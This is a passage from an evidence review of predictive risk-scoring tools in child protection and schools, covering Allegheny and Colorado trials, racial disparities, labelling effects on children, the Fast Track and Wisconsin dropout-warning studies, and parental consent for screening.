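During the first year of Allegheny's tool, a fault caused it to display some incorrect scores, which made it possible to test whether workers follow a wrong score. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the scores that a working system would have shown. Allegheny County DHS reports that the decisions were more consistent with the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen.

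They could do this because they had heard the allegation and could look up many of the same records as the model. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was generally close to the true one. Screeners might still defer to a score that is far off, such as a 20 that should have been a 5.

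Workers also disagree with scores that the system has calculated correctly. In an early study of the tool, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default decisions to investigate. Disagreeing can be sensible because the score leaves out the reason for the call. Under Colorado law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the child's score is therefore low. They cannot investigate a family, even one with a long history, if the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect.

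The screeners' accounts are less encouraging than the county's summary of their behaviour. Allegheny screeners interviewed for a 2022 study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to work out what raised the score, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. Some felt pressure to agree with the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. The right to override a score is less useful if overriding takes effort and the screener can't tell why the score is high.

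Using the scores alone to decide whom to investigate would not obviously improve on this. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with an assumption that favoured the model, children would have done no better than when workers made the choice with the score in hand. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than it did when workers decided without the score.

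### Racial disparities

About 13% of Allegheny's population is Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the tool arrived, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar risk scores and other characteristics, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

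The gap in removals within three months also roughly halved. It fell by an estimated 1.7 points, though this is statistically significant only at the 10% level. For this comparison, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a control group, since the county investigates all of them with or without the tool.

An agency can close a racial gap in investigation rates by investigating more white families, and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, argued that anyone who claims success on those grounds is "missing the point" (NCCPR, 2019). The published estimates partly answer this objection. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by about four percentage points for reports involving Black children and by less than one point for other reports. Among the highest-risk reports, however, investigations became more common, and the gap narrowed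 because the rate rose more for white children. The objection is fair for that group, although the extra investigations may have found children in danger.

Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to check this by counting two kinds of mistake. They called a dismissed report a false negative if a removal followed within six months, and an investigation a false positive if none did. These are the results for every 1,000 discretionary reports:

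| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| False negatives, Black children | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| False positives, white children | 370 | 356 |
| False positives, Black children | 428 | 412 |

Both kinds of mistake became less common in both groups. But the definitions again use removal as a proxy for harm. A child who suffers unnoticed after the county dismisses a report will not be counted as a false negative, because the county can't remove a child it doesn't know is being harmed. A visit that doesn't end in removal may also help the family, so it can be wrong to call it a false positive.

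There are other reasons for caution. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among high-risk reports. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and disclose an interest in a data analytics company. The county's 2024 review quotes an earlier version of their work, in which the gap for the highest-risk reports fell by 83%, but the published estimate is 65%.

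Outside evaluators reached broadly similar conclusions. According to the county's review, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that the gap in investigations fell by 32%. But their earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), reported that the tool may have slightly reduced one measure of accuracy.

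The Colorado trial provides little evidence on race. Grimon and Mills report that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and that the gap disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider disparities in Northampton. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research finding that such tools increased investigations of poorer families in other counties.

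### The critics and the county's replies

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions, argued that the Allegheny tool's developers had presented policy choices in its design as technical ones. Showing the highest score in the household, for example, disadvantages larger families because each additional child is another chance of a high score. Variables that record whether someone has ever been in jail or used certain services also count against a parent who has since recovered and cannot change them.

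The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department's civil rights lawyers were looking into the tool after complaints that it could discriminate against parents with disabilities. The data include records of mental health care, so a parent who seeks treatment may receive a higher score than one with the same illness who avoids doctors. This could discourage people from getting help.

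The county can reply that the score only opens an inquiry, that a person makes the decision, and that screeners could look up much of this history before the tool existed. It also commissioned an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, chiefly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Erin Dalton, the department's director, accepts that the data contain biases but told StateScoop that the tools still help workers make less biased decisions than they would by instinct.

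The evidence on racial gaps supports Dalton, but it doesn't settle the complaint about disability, because a tool can narrow one disparity and create another. The Colorado model suggests that Allegheny may not need disability data. Its developers left out both disability and race, and its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 in Allegheny. The comparison is not exact, because the Colorado team had data on far more children, but Allegheny could retrain its model without disability data and publish the difference in accuracy.

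The county's response to affected families is weaker. In 2022 Logan Stapleton and colleagues held discussions with 35 people, including parents and social workers, who were mostly hostile to predictive tools. The county's review says their concerns "did not appear justified" and points out that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. But some participants held views about policy that a study of racial gaps can't refute. They wanted the money spent on the tools to go to families instead, or wanted a say in how agencies use them.

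### Tools that agencies dropped

Illinois stopped using a commercial tool in 2017 after the state's child welfare director called it unreliable. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, while some children died without a useful warning. If those probabilities had been accurate, about 3,700 of the children would have died or suffered serious injury. The tool was severely miscalibrated, on an outcome much rarer than removal. Caseworkers could not have responded urgently to so many alerts.

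Oregon's human services department stopped using a screening algorithm in 2022 because of concern that it would affect Black families disproportionately. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that California abandoned a planned tool partly for similar reasons. Neither decision shows that the tool predicted badly, and neither state ran a trial to test whether its workers were less biased without one.

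In England, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, tested machine learning with four local authorities and reported the results in 2020. Its researchers built 32 models to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would escalate. They had set an average precision of 65% in advance as the minimum for a useful model, and none reached it. On average, the models missed about four in five of the children at risk. These children were already known to social services, so a higher base rate does not guarantee a useful model.

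Japan's government spent about a billion yen on an AI system to help officials decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Japanese press reports in 2025 said that officials tested the system on 100 past cases, found its scores doubtful in about 60, and shelved it. Testing on old cases costs little compared with development, and a smaller test earlier would have saved the government money.

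American policy is nonetheless moving towards wider use of predictive models. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes new federal grants and guidance that encourage agencies to try them. Mathematica works for agencies that adopt these models, but it warns that even a technically strong model can fail if an agency applies it to the wrong problem.

### What carries over to behavioural screening

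The Colorado trial is the best evidence advocates of behavioural screening have that a modestly accurate model can help a trained worker. The model's AUC of 0.76 is no better than that of many models of youth offending. If the trial's estimate is right, the children benefited because a team heard the allegation, saw the score, discussed both and could send somebody to the house.

Most behavioural screening would begin without an allegation. If a model flags a quiet nine-year-old as a future offender, the teacher has no recent event to compare with the score, a comparison that seems to have helped in Colorado. The model would also have less useful data, because most of the Colorado tool's predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with child protection, and most pupils have none. Allegheny has since built a separate model that scores newborns without waiting for a report, which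 removes the safeguard of a specific allegation within child protection too.

The base rate would fall as well. Suppose courts remove 8% of reported children within two years, but only 0.5% of all children. If a score of 20 means a 48% risk among reported children, it multiplies their odds of removal by about eleven. The same evidence about a child from the general population would mean a risk of about 5%. A team that investigated every such child would visit about 19 other families for each one that would have a child removed.

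The child protection trials tested a score together with the people who received it. In Larimer County, about 170 workers took part in these meetings, and the law required them to have evidence other than the score before they investigated. Many schools have one counsellor for several hundred pupils. If a district sends the flags to someone with no time to look into them, or straight to the police, neither trial gives reason to expect a benefit.

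## What being flagged does to a child

A flag affects a child only when somebody acts on it or the child finds out about it. Suppose a model flags a nine-year-old boy who would never have become violent. His teacher may see the flag and treat him with more suspicion. He may hear about it and start to think of himself as a bad kid. Staff may watch him more closely and write down behaviour they overlook in other pupils. The school may send him to a programme, which could help him, waste his time or make him worse. These effects determine the harm and benefit in the cost-based threshold, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

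### How adults react to a label

Most research on adults' reactions concerns the word "psychopathy". *Juvenile Psychopath*, a 2002 paper, raised questions about using the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist to decide sentences and transfers to adult court. Psychologists test whether the word itself does damage by giving people the same written case with and without it.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues gave 260 juvenile probation officers mock psychological evaluations and asked them to recommend what should happen to the young person. The evaluations differed in whether they described a history of antisocial behaviour, whether they described psychopathic traits, and which diagnosis they gave (psychopathy, conduct disorder or none).

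The history had the largest effect, changing the officers' recommendations by 0.50 to 0.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d). At 0.79, an officer who read about the history would be harsher than one who didn't about 71% of the time. The described traits had a more limited effect, and the diagnostic labels had very little effect.

In a similar experiment, 326 judges each read one of twelve versions, and the results were much the same. A history of antisocial behaviour affected six of nine judgements, with effect sizes (d) between 0.33 and 1.27. Psychopathic traits affected fewer, and neither label made the judges harsher. But only about 100 judges saw each label, too few to reliably detect a small effect (d = 0.2).

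Clinicians and jurors seem more sensitive to labels. Prasad and Kimonis (2018), in *Effects of the "Limited Prosocial Emotions" Specifier for Conduct Disorder*, describe a study by Rockett, Murrie and Boccaccini in which forensic clinicians thought young people diagnosed with psychopathy were more likely to reoffend violently than those with conduct disorder alone. In their own experiment, 294 Americans eligible for jury service saw a young offender with conduct disorder as more dangerous and less treatable than one with no diagnosis, and recommended a more restrictive sentence. Adding the "limited prosocial emotions" label, which marks callous-unemotional traits, made no further difference.

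In one of their results, however, the jurors recommended less restrictive sentences when a description of callous traits came with the diagnosis than when it came without one, perhaps because a diagnosis makes bad behaviour look more like an illness. Similarly, *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, which was not about young offenders, found that people who read a case with a diagnostic label thought the person had slightly less control over the problem and was slightly more suitable for professional treatment.

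In *'A Psychopath by Any Other Name?'* (2017), 326 people attending jury duty read about a boy with conduct disorder. A description of callous traits made them see him as more dangerous and more evil. Also calling him a "psychopath" somewhat increased support for punishment and for compulsory treatment.

Berryessa and Wohlstetter (2019), in *The psychopathic "label" and effects on punishment outcomes*, pooled 22 such studies of adult and young offenders. The figures are effect sizes (d).

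| Judgement | Psychopathy label compared with no diagnosis | Psychopathy label compared with another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher sentence | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More dangerous | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| More treatable | −0.30 | 0.02 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, so any psychiatric diagnosis may do about as much damage as "psychopathy". The 0.58 for dangerousness also overstates the label's effect, because many of the studies described psychopathic traits as well as using the label. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the article, *Concerns regarding the potential negative effects of the psychopathy "label"*, the label and traits together had more than five times the effect of the label alone. People who work in criminal justice saw labelled offenders as more dangerous but did not sentence them significantly more harshly.

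More worryingly, the label made people see juvenile offenders as less treatable, though it had no significant effect for adults. Clinicians reacted more strongly than other groups. They often decide who gets a place in therapy, so a label meant to direct help to a child could instead keep that child out of therapy.

An AI flag could have more or less influence than these labels. The judges and probation officers had a whole case to read, and they sensibly gave more weight to what the young person had done. A teacher who receives only the words "high risk" has no account of the child's behaviour to weigh against them. But a risk category from a computer may frighten people less than the word "psychopath". All of these experiments also used imaginary people, and a judge may behave differently with a real fifteen-year-old in the courtroom.

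### Teachers' expectations

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, which described their experiment in a California elementary school. They told teachers that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to "bloom" that school year, but they had picked the names at random. First-graders on the list gained about 15 IQ points more than their classmates, and second-graders about 10 more. The list made no clear difference to older children.

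Later experiments found much smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 of them in 1984, and the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. It was largest when teachers got the false information before they knew the pupils, and close to zero when they had taught the pupils for more than two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do happen in classrooms but are usually small and tend to fade. In their view, teachers' expectations predict results mainly because the expectations are accurate. They thought the effects might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

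These modest averages are only partly reassuring. Most of the experiments raised teachers' expectations, because researchers can't ethically tell a teacher that a randomly chosen child is dangerous. A flag for antisocial behaviour would lower those expectations. Conduct also leaves more room for interpretation than an IQ test, since one teacher may see a shove in the corridor as play and another as an assault. In 2015 Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt asked teachers to read about a pupil who misbehaved twice in minor ways. When the pupil had a stereotypically black name, the second incident troubled the teachers more and they wanted harsher discipline for it.

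Raudenbush's finding about timing suggests that schools could reduce the effect of false flags by waiting a few weeks into the school year before sending flags to teachers, so that each teacher forms an independent opinion of the children first. Schools would naturally want to send them in September, but a false flag would have the most influence then because the teachers don't yet know the children.

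### What the child makes of it

Labelling theory, which sociologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, holds that children whom others treat as delinquents may come to see themselves that way and act accordingly. The idea is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on whether risk scores have this effect.

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes two former pupils on the state's practice of labelling some children "high risk" of dropping out. Kennise Perry, who had a difficult childhood and credits people who gave her a second chance, said of the labels, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Neither former pupil describes seeing a score and changing because of it.

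*Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study of machine learning in education, warns that showing risk scores directly to students or staff can worsen students' results. One professor interviewed for the study was uncomfortable with showing students a ranking by risk, or with telling them that one existed and refusing to show it. Schools would face the same dilemma with behavioural flags. They could keep a flag secret, but a boy taken out of class every Thursday for an anger management group will probably work out that he has been flagged.

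*How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) tested the effect of such labels on university students by comparing those who scored just above and just below the cutoff for recommending remedial writing. If the label did substantial damage, grades should have jumped at the cutoff, but neither grades nor the chance of passing first-year writing did. However, a recommendation to take an extra writing course is a very mild label, and an eighteen-year-old has a more settled self-image than a nine-year-old.

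### Contact with the justice system

Arrests and court hearings label a young person more officially than any score does. Researchers have run many trials that randomly assigned young people already in trouble to either processing by the juvenile justice system or diversion from it. In *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013) summarise their Campbell Collaboration review of 29 such trials with 7,304 young people. Half the trials compared processing with diversion to a service such as family counselling, and the rest with simple release.

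Processing did not reduce crime. At the first follow-up, the processed group did worse than the comparison group by 0.11 standard deviations on the share of young people who offended again, which the review equates to 5 to 6% more delinquency. At the longest follow-up, the difference was 0.15 standard deviations. The processed group also did worse on the number and severity of offences and on self-reported behaviour.

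Not all of these results are firm, since three of the five averages have confidence intervals that include zero and about three-quarters of the trials date from before 1990. The results also depend on what processing was compared with. It made almost no difference to the share who reoffended (0.04) when the alternative was release without services, but the gap was larger (0.16) when the diverted group got a service. Some of the apparent harm of processing may therefore be the benefit of counselling. Either way, the trials provide no evidence that early contact with the court deters children from offending again.

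Longitudinal studies can suggest how the harm comes about, though they can't rule out that the young people who got caught were different to begin with. In 2006 Jón Gunnar Bernburg, Marvin Krohn and Craig Rivera reported that teenagers in Rochester, New York, who had been through the juvenile justice system were more likely to join a gang soon afterwards or to have delinquent friends, which helped to explain their later offending. ACAMH's *Is formal processing through the juvenile justice system* describes a study by Emily Robertson and colleagues, who followed more than 1,200 boys for three years after a first arrest for a mild or moderate offence. The researchers concluded that minimising boys' contact with the system can greatly improve their outcomes.

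In Robertson's study, formal processing did less harm to boys with high callous-unemotional traits than to other boys. Most arrested boys don't have high levels of these traits. If the result holds up, formal processing does the most harm to ordinary boys, who probably make up most of the false positives.

Everyone in the diversion trials had already come to the authorities' notice, but a screening model would also flag children who have done nothing. Petrosino and colleagues warn against "net-widening", meaning putting young people into diversion programmes when officials would otherwise have left them alone. A flag could easily lead to that, even if the school sends the child to a counsellor rather than the police.

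### Closer watching and the next model

A flag can also make a child's record worse without changing the child's behaviour. Suppose two boys, Sam and Lee, each break a school rule ten times a year. Their school suspends any pupil who collects three written reports in a year. Its model puts Sam's risk of suspension at 7.5% and Lee's at 6.5%, and the threshold for a flag is 7%, so the school flags only Sam. Teachers normally write up one incident in ten, but because they watch Sam more closely, they write up one in five of his.

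| | Sam (flagged) | Lee (not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Times he breaks a rule | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a report each time | 20% | 10% |
| Average number of reports | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of three or more reports | 32% | 7% |

Twice as much watching makes Sam more than four times as likely to be suspended. Out of 100 boys like Sam, about 32 will be suspended, compared with about 7 out of 100 boys like Lee. An administrator who checks the model will conclude that its flags are very informative. When the school retrains the model on these records, it will assign a 32% risk to boys like Sam and a 7% risk to boys like Lee. The gap will have grown from one percentage point to 25, even though the two boys still behave identically.

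The two police districts described earlier had different recording rates before anyone built a model. Here the flag creates the difference, so even a school with even-handed teachers could end up with distorted data. The bias would be hard to see because each report describes something Sam really did.

Some evidence suggests that this happens after an arrest. In 2014 Akiva Liberman, David Kirk and KiDeuk Kim matched 43 young people in Chicago who had been arrested for the first time with 126 similar ones who had not. The arrested group later offended more, but the increase in later arrests was considerably larger and mostly independent of the increase in offending. Liberman and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the authorities treated the arrested group. The estimate is imprecise because that group was so small, and the matching may have missed differences between the groups. But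 the study had separate measures of what the young people did and what the police recorded, which schools rarely have.

Closer attention sometimes helps a child, since a teacher who notices a quarrel early can stop the fight. A school can reduce the distortion this attention causes in behaviour reports by not telling the people who write them which children are flagged, or by asking pupils confidentially about their own behaviour. The first option is awkward because the teachers who write the reports would usually also have to help the flagged children.

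### Help that did harm

In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the Massachusetts project whose predictions Wedge described, researchers sorted 506 boys into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. The programme deliberately included average boys as well as difficult ones. Counsellors visited the families about twice a month for an average of more than five years. They gave advice, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp.

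According to *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, assessments in 1948 and 1956 found that the program had no effect on crime, but a third in the late 1970s found harm. The treated men were more likely than the others to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism and mental illness, and to have lower-status jobs.

Joan McCord, who led that follow-up, also found that about two-thirds of the treated men thought the programme had helped them. Without the control group, the programme would have looked like a success. McCord's later work found the damage mainly among boys who had been to summer camp more than once, which suggests that boys at the camps encouraged one another to misbehave. This explanation is reasonable, but McCord looked for it after finding the harm, and nobody had assigned boys to camp at random.

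Scared Straight programmes did harm much faster. They bring teenagers who have offended, or seem likely to, into a prison, where inmates try to frighten them by describing life inside. A Campbell review last updated in 2013 found nine randomised trials. In the seven it could pool, the visits raised the odds of later offending by about two-thirds. If 30% of the teenagers would otherwise have offended, the visits would increase this to about 42%. For such a programme, B in the threshold rule is negative, so even a perfectly accurate flag would do harm.

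### Fast Track

Fast Track, an American trial that began in 1991, comes closest to what supporters of screening have in mind. It screened children in kindergarten, gave those at highest risk ten years of help and followed them into adulthood. *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* (McCabe, Godwin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial chose the children.

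The researchers picked 55 schools in areas with high crime and poverty in Durham, Nashville, Seattle and rural Pennsylvania. Teachers rated 9,594 kindergarten children for conduct problems in class. The researchers then approached the parents of the 40% with the highest scores in each site and year, and 3,274 agreed to answer questions about behaviour at home. The researchers put the two scores on a common scale and added them to get a single measure of risk. They recruited children from the highest score down until each group was full, for a total of 891 children, about 9% of those screened.

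This is two-stage screening with a different adult at each stage. *Pathways of intergenerational transmission of depression* excluded some children who might need help most: those in foster care and those whose parents did not speak English or planned to move within a year.

Clusters of schools were randomly assigned to receive the programme or not, with 445 children in the intervention group and 446 in the control group. In elementary school, the intervention families were offered parenting groups, home visits, tutoring and "friendship groups" that taught social skills. The children's classes also had lessons on emotions and resolving problems with other people. Later sessions covered peer pressure, drugs and jobs, and from grades seven to ten each young person had an individual plan.

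The programme reduced aggression in elementary school and arrests in adolescence. At 25, 59% of the intervention group had at least one psychiatric or substance use problem, compared with 69% of the control group. That is one fewer person with such a problem for every ten children who went through the ten-year programme, a substantial effect for prevention. The intervention group also had fewer convictions.

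By age 31 the difference was gone, with 44% of the intervention group and 43% of the control group reporting a problem. McCabe and colleagues suggest that the control group caught up because such problems tend to decline with age anyway. The shares with an adult conviction were also almost the same, at 58% and 57%.

McCabe and colleagues emphasise a more hopeful analysis, in which the programme improved children's social skills and those skills were associated with fewer convictions and less drug use at age 31. But only the programme was randomly assigned, so children who gained these skills may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The researchers also tested 28 outcomes for effects of the programme that did not run through the skills it taught. They found two, both unfavourable. The treated group was less likely to work full time and more likely to have a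 drug conviction. With 28 tests, one or two such results could easily occur by chance. People in the treated group had also had more children of their own, which may explain why fewer worked full time.

An effect that lasts until age 25 is still worth having, because it covers the peak years for crime. Some benefits may also have reached the next generation. McCabe and colleagues cite follow-ups at age 34 that found healthier family environments and less use of health services by the participants' children.

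The control group shows how well the screen predicted. By age 31, 57% of its members had an adult conviction and 40% had one for violence. Those rates are high for children picked out at six, but the schools were in high-crime areas, and we would need the rate among unselected classmates to judge how much the screen added. For the 60% with no adult conviction for violence, the trial's value lies in the kind of help it offered, since parenting groups and tutoring can do a child good whether or not the forecast was right.

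Fast Track can't show what a flag does by itself, because the researchers screened and selected the children in both groups. It tested ten years of intensive help, which cost roughly $58,000 per child, so a school that buys a screening model and adds a few counselling sessions should not expect the same results.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Researchers have directly tested the effect of a risk label in Wisconsin, although the label predicted whether pupils would fail to graduate on time, not how they would behave. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to rate the pupil's risk as low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 pupils.

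The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of the high-risk pupils. Most high-risk labels were therefore false alarms, but pupils with that label were much more likely to miss graduating on time.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the label's effect with a method called regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just above and just below a cutoff. The system added a small margin of error to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically the same, but only the first gets the label. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is probably the reason.

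Among 1,888 pupils very close to the cutoff, being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect or helped quite a lot. Being labelled moderate-risk instead of low-risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

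The lower end of that interval is relevant to concerns about stigma because it makes a net loss of more than about two points unlikely. The estimate combines any help the label brought with any damage it did. It applies only to pupils near the cutoff, and a label might affect pupils with a very high predicted risk differently.

Little is known about what the schools did with the labels. The state advised them to attend to high-risk pupils first, and counsellors mostly used the scores to sort pupils entering ninth grade, whose teachers would not yet know them. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no set rules for acting on the scores, and the state did not systematically collect data on the help they gave. If many schools did nothing, the labels would have had little chance to help or harm pupils.

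Randomised trials of similar warning systems have had mixed results. In one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the system slightly reduced chronic absence. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions, which were the outcome closest to behaviour. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, reports fewer failed courses in the same trial.

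Perdomo and colleagues also question whether anyone needed individual scores. Wisconsin is so segregated that facts about a pupil's school and district predicted graduation nearly as well as the full model, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". It would also avoid labelling individual children. The researchers warn that targeting schools may not work in places with a different social geography, such as New York City, and they did not test whether it works for violence.

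A dropout label is probably easier on a child than a label for future violence. A teacher who hears that a girl may not graduate will probably offer her tutoring, but if he hears that she may hurt someone, he may sit her apart from the others or call the police. Perdomo and colleagues say that a good warning should be a "self-negating prophecy", which brings help that prevents the predicted outcome. A violence flag could also bring such help, but it could instead make the child more likely to become violent.

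No one appears to have directly tested an AI flag for antisocial behaviour in a trial yet. Such a trial would flag children, randomly choose whether their teachers see the flags, and compare how the two groups fare. The child protection trials in Colorado and Northampton used this design with scores for the risk of harm to children, and found benefits. Without a similar trial for children's own behaviour, a school that starts flagging pupils has to guess at the effect from studies of hypothetical court cases, dropout warnings and programmes that began before the software existed.

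## Who consents when the person screened is a child

A nine-year-old can't legally consent to most things, so a parent or guardian normally gives permission instead, which is called proxy consent. Researchers usually also seek the child's own agreement, called assent. Under US research rules, assent requires the child to agree actively, so merely not objecting doesn't count.

Parents consent for a child because they know the child better than officials do, and because the law presumes they act in the child's interest. In Parham v. J.R. (1979), the US Supreme Court relied on that presumption when it let parents have their children admitted to state mental hospitals. But the Court also required a neutral person, such as a doctor, to check that each child needed to be there.

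Older children can often reason about such decisions. In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave imaginary treatment decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less but mostly preferred sensible options. On that evidence, a 14-year-old's refusal deserves a lot of weight, and a 9-year-old is worth asking even if a parent has the final say.

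### Parents with an interest of their own

The presumption is safe enough for a hearing test, where parents have no stake beyond the child's health. Behavioural screening often gives them one.

The inputs may include parents' records. The New South Wales models drew on the records of about 459,000 parents, including mothers' fines and fathers' drug and alcohol diagnoses. If the state asked a mother to consent to such a score, she would be deciding whether it could use her records as well as her child's, and possibly those of an absent father who had never consented.

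A flag can also have consequences for the parent, such as a visit from child protection. In England and Wales, a court can order the parent of a child who offends to attend parenting sessions, and can fine a parent who doesn't comply. A violent father therefore has good reason to refuse consent, and the children in most danger may be the ones who go unscreened. For such cases, US research rules let an ethics board waive parental permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, if another safeguard replaces it.

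Other parents may agree too easily. A mother who has waited a year for help with her son may accept a label that he will resent at 16.

In the study by Berluti and colleagues, the parent who gave written consent also answered questions about the family's psychiatric history and filled in the checklist used to label the child. Some of the children might have disputed the result. They gave written assent to take part in the study, but that assent did not cover what the parent wrote about them.

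### What families learn and what they can refuse

Families have the most say where a prediction can affect them least, as three existing arrangements show.

| | Research with consent (ABCD study) | Research on linked records (New South Wales) | Operational tool (Allegheny County) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the family learns | What the study involves, before joining | Only what the government publishes | That the county uses a tool, but not the score |
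| What the family can refuse | Taking part | Nothing | Nothing, once somebody has reported the child |
| Whether a score can affect this child | No | No | Yes |

Several of the models of conduct problems used data from the ABCD families, who had agreed to take part in a long study of brain development. They did not separately approve each later analysis, which is normal for shared research data. Many of the children will turn 18 during the study, and from then on their own consent is required.

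In New South Wales, nobody asked the families for consent. The dataset rests on a public interest direction, which the state's Privacy Commissioner makes with the Attorney General's approval to waive parts of privacy law for a particular project. The current one, the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Direction under section 41(1) of the Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act*, covers everyone born since 1990 as well as their relatives and carers. It allows agencies to hand over information they lawfully collected for another purpose without consent for the new use, and it provides no way to opt out.

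The direction does contain safeguards. A linkage centre replaces names with arbitrary numbers before analysts see the data, and the project must report any breach to the Commissioner within 48 hours of confirming it. Paragraph 11 forbids using the information to single out an individual for a service or any other government intervention. The New South Wales models are therefore legal as research, but the present direction does not allow anyone to use this dataset to flag actual children.

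That makes the lack of consent easier to defend. Asking several hundred thousand people would be slow and expensive, refusals would distort the results, and no score comes back to any child. The legal basis is still rather weak. According to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Public Interest Directions*, such waivers are generally meant to be temporary, and a code of practice may be better for longer projects. This dataset has relied on waivers since at least 2021, and the current waiver expires on 13 January 2027.

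Research on data without names can also affect people who never agreed to it. In *Privacy, Consent, and Trust* (2019), Benn, Williamson and colleagues warn of "predictive privacy harms", which arise when analysts infer something sensitive from data that people gave for other reasons. A family that tells a midwife about smoking has not agreed to have that information used to predict which babies will offend. Individual consent wouldn't fully solve this, because the finding about Aboriginal children applies to families who refused as much as to those who agreed.

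Families know the least about the screening tools in daily use. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and their lawyers could not find out the families' scores. The county lets parents opt out of its separate model for newborns, but parents who miss the notice in effect consent to it.

### Opting in and opting out

Schools often use opt-out (passive) consent, which means they send a letter home and treat silence as permission. Under opt-in (active) consent, a child takes part only if a parent signs.

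In Merriken v. Cressman (1973), an American court considered a Pennsylvania school district's plan to give eighth-graders a questionnaire to identify likely future drug abusers. The district's first letter to parents treated silence as consent, and a later version asked for a signature. The judge stopped the programme anyway, because the letter read like an advertisement and left out the risks, including the risk of wrongly labelling a child, so even a parent who signed would not have given informed consent. The judge also thought that a label that might follow a child for life required a margin of error close to zero, which no current behavioural model comes near achieving.

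Opt-in consent reduces participation. In a 2003 review, Beth Tigges found that studies of risky behaviour in adolescents typically enrolled 30% to 60% of pupils when they required parents' written permission, far fewer than when silence counted as consent. Several studies have found that the missing pupils tend to do worse at school and use more drugs. In 2008 Mariette Chartier and colleagues reported that when a depression screening programme in Seattle schools switched to opt-in, participation fell from roughly 85% to 66%, and a smaller share of participants screened positive.

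The choice between opt-in and opt-out consent affects the accuracy of flags as well as their number. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pupils will later be arrested for violence, and that a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. Under opt-out, 900 pupils take part, including 45 of the 50. Under opt-in, 500 take part, including 15 of the 50. About 24% of flags would then be correct under opt-out, compared with 16% under opt-in.

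| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils screened | 900 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 27 | 9 |
| False flags | 86 | 49 |
| PPV | 24% | 16% |

Asking permission lowers the base rate among the children screened, so a school that switches to opt-in consent can't keep quoting its earlier positive predictive value.

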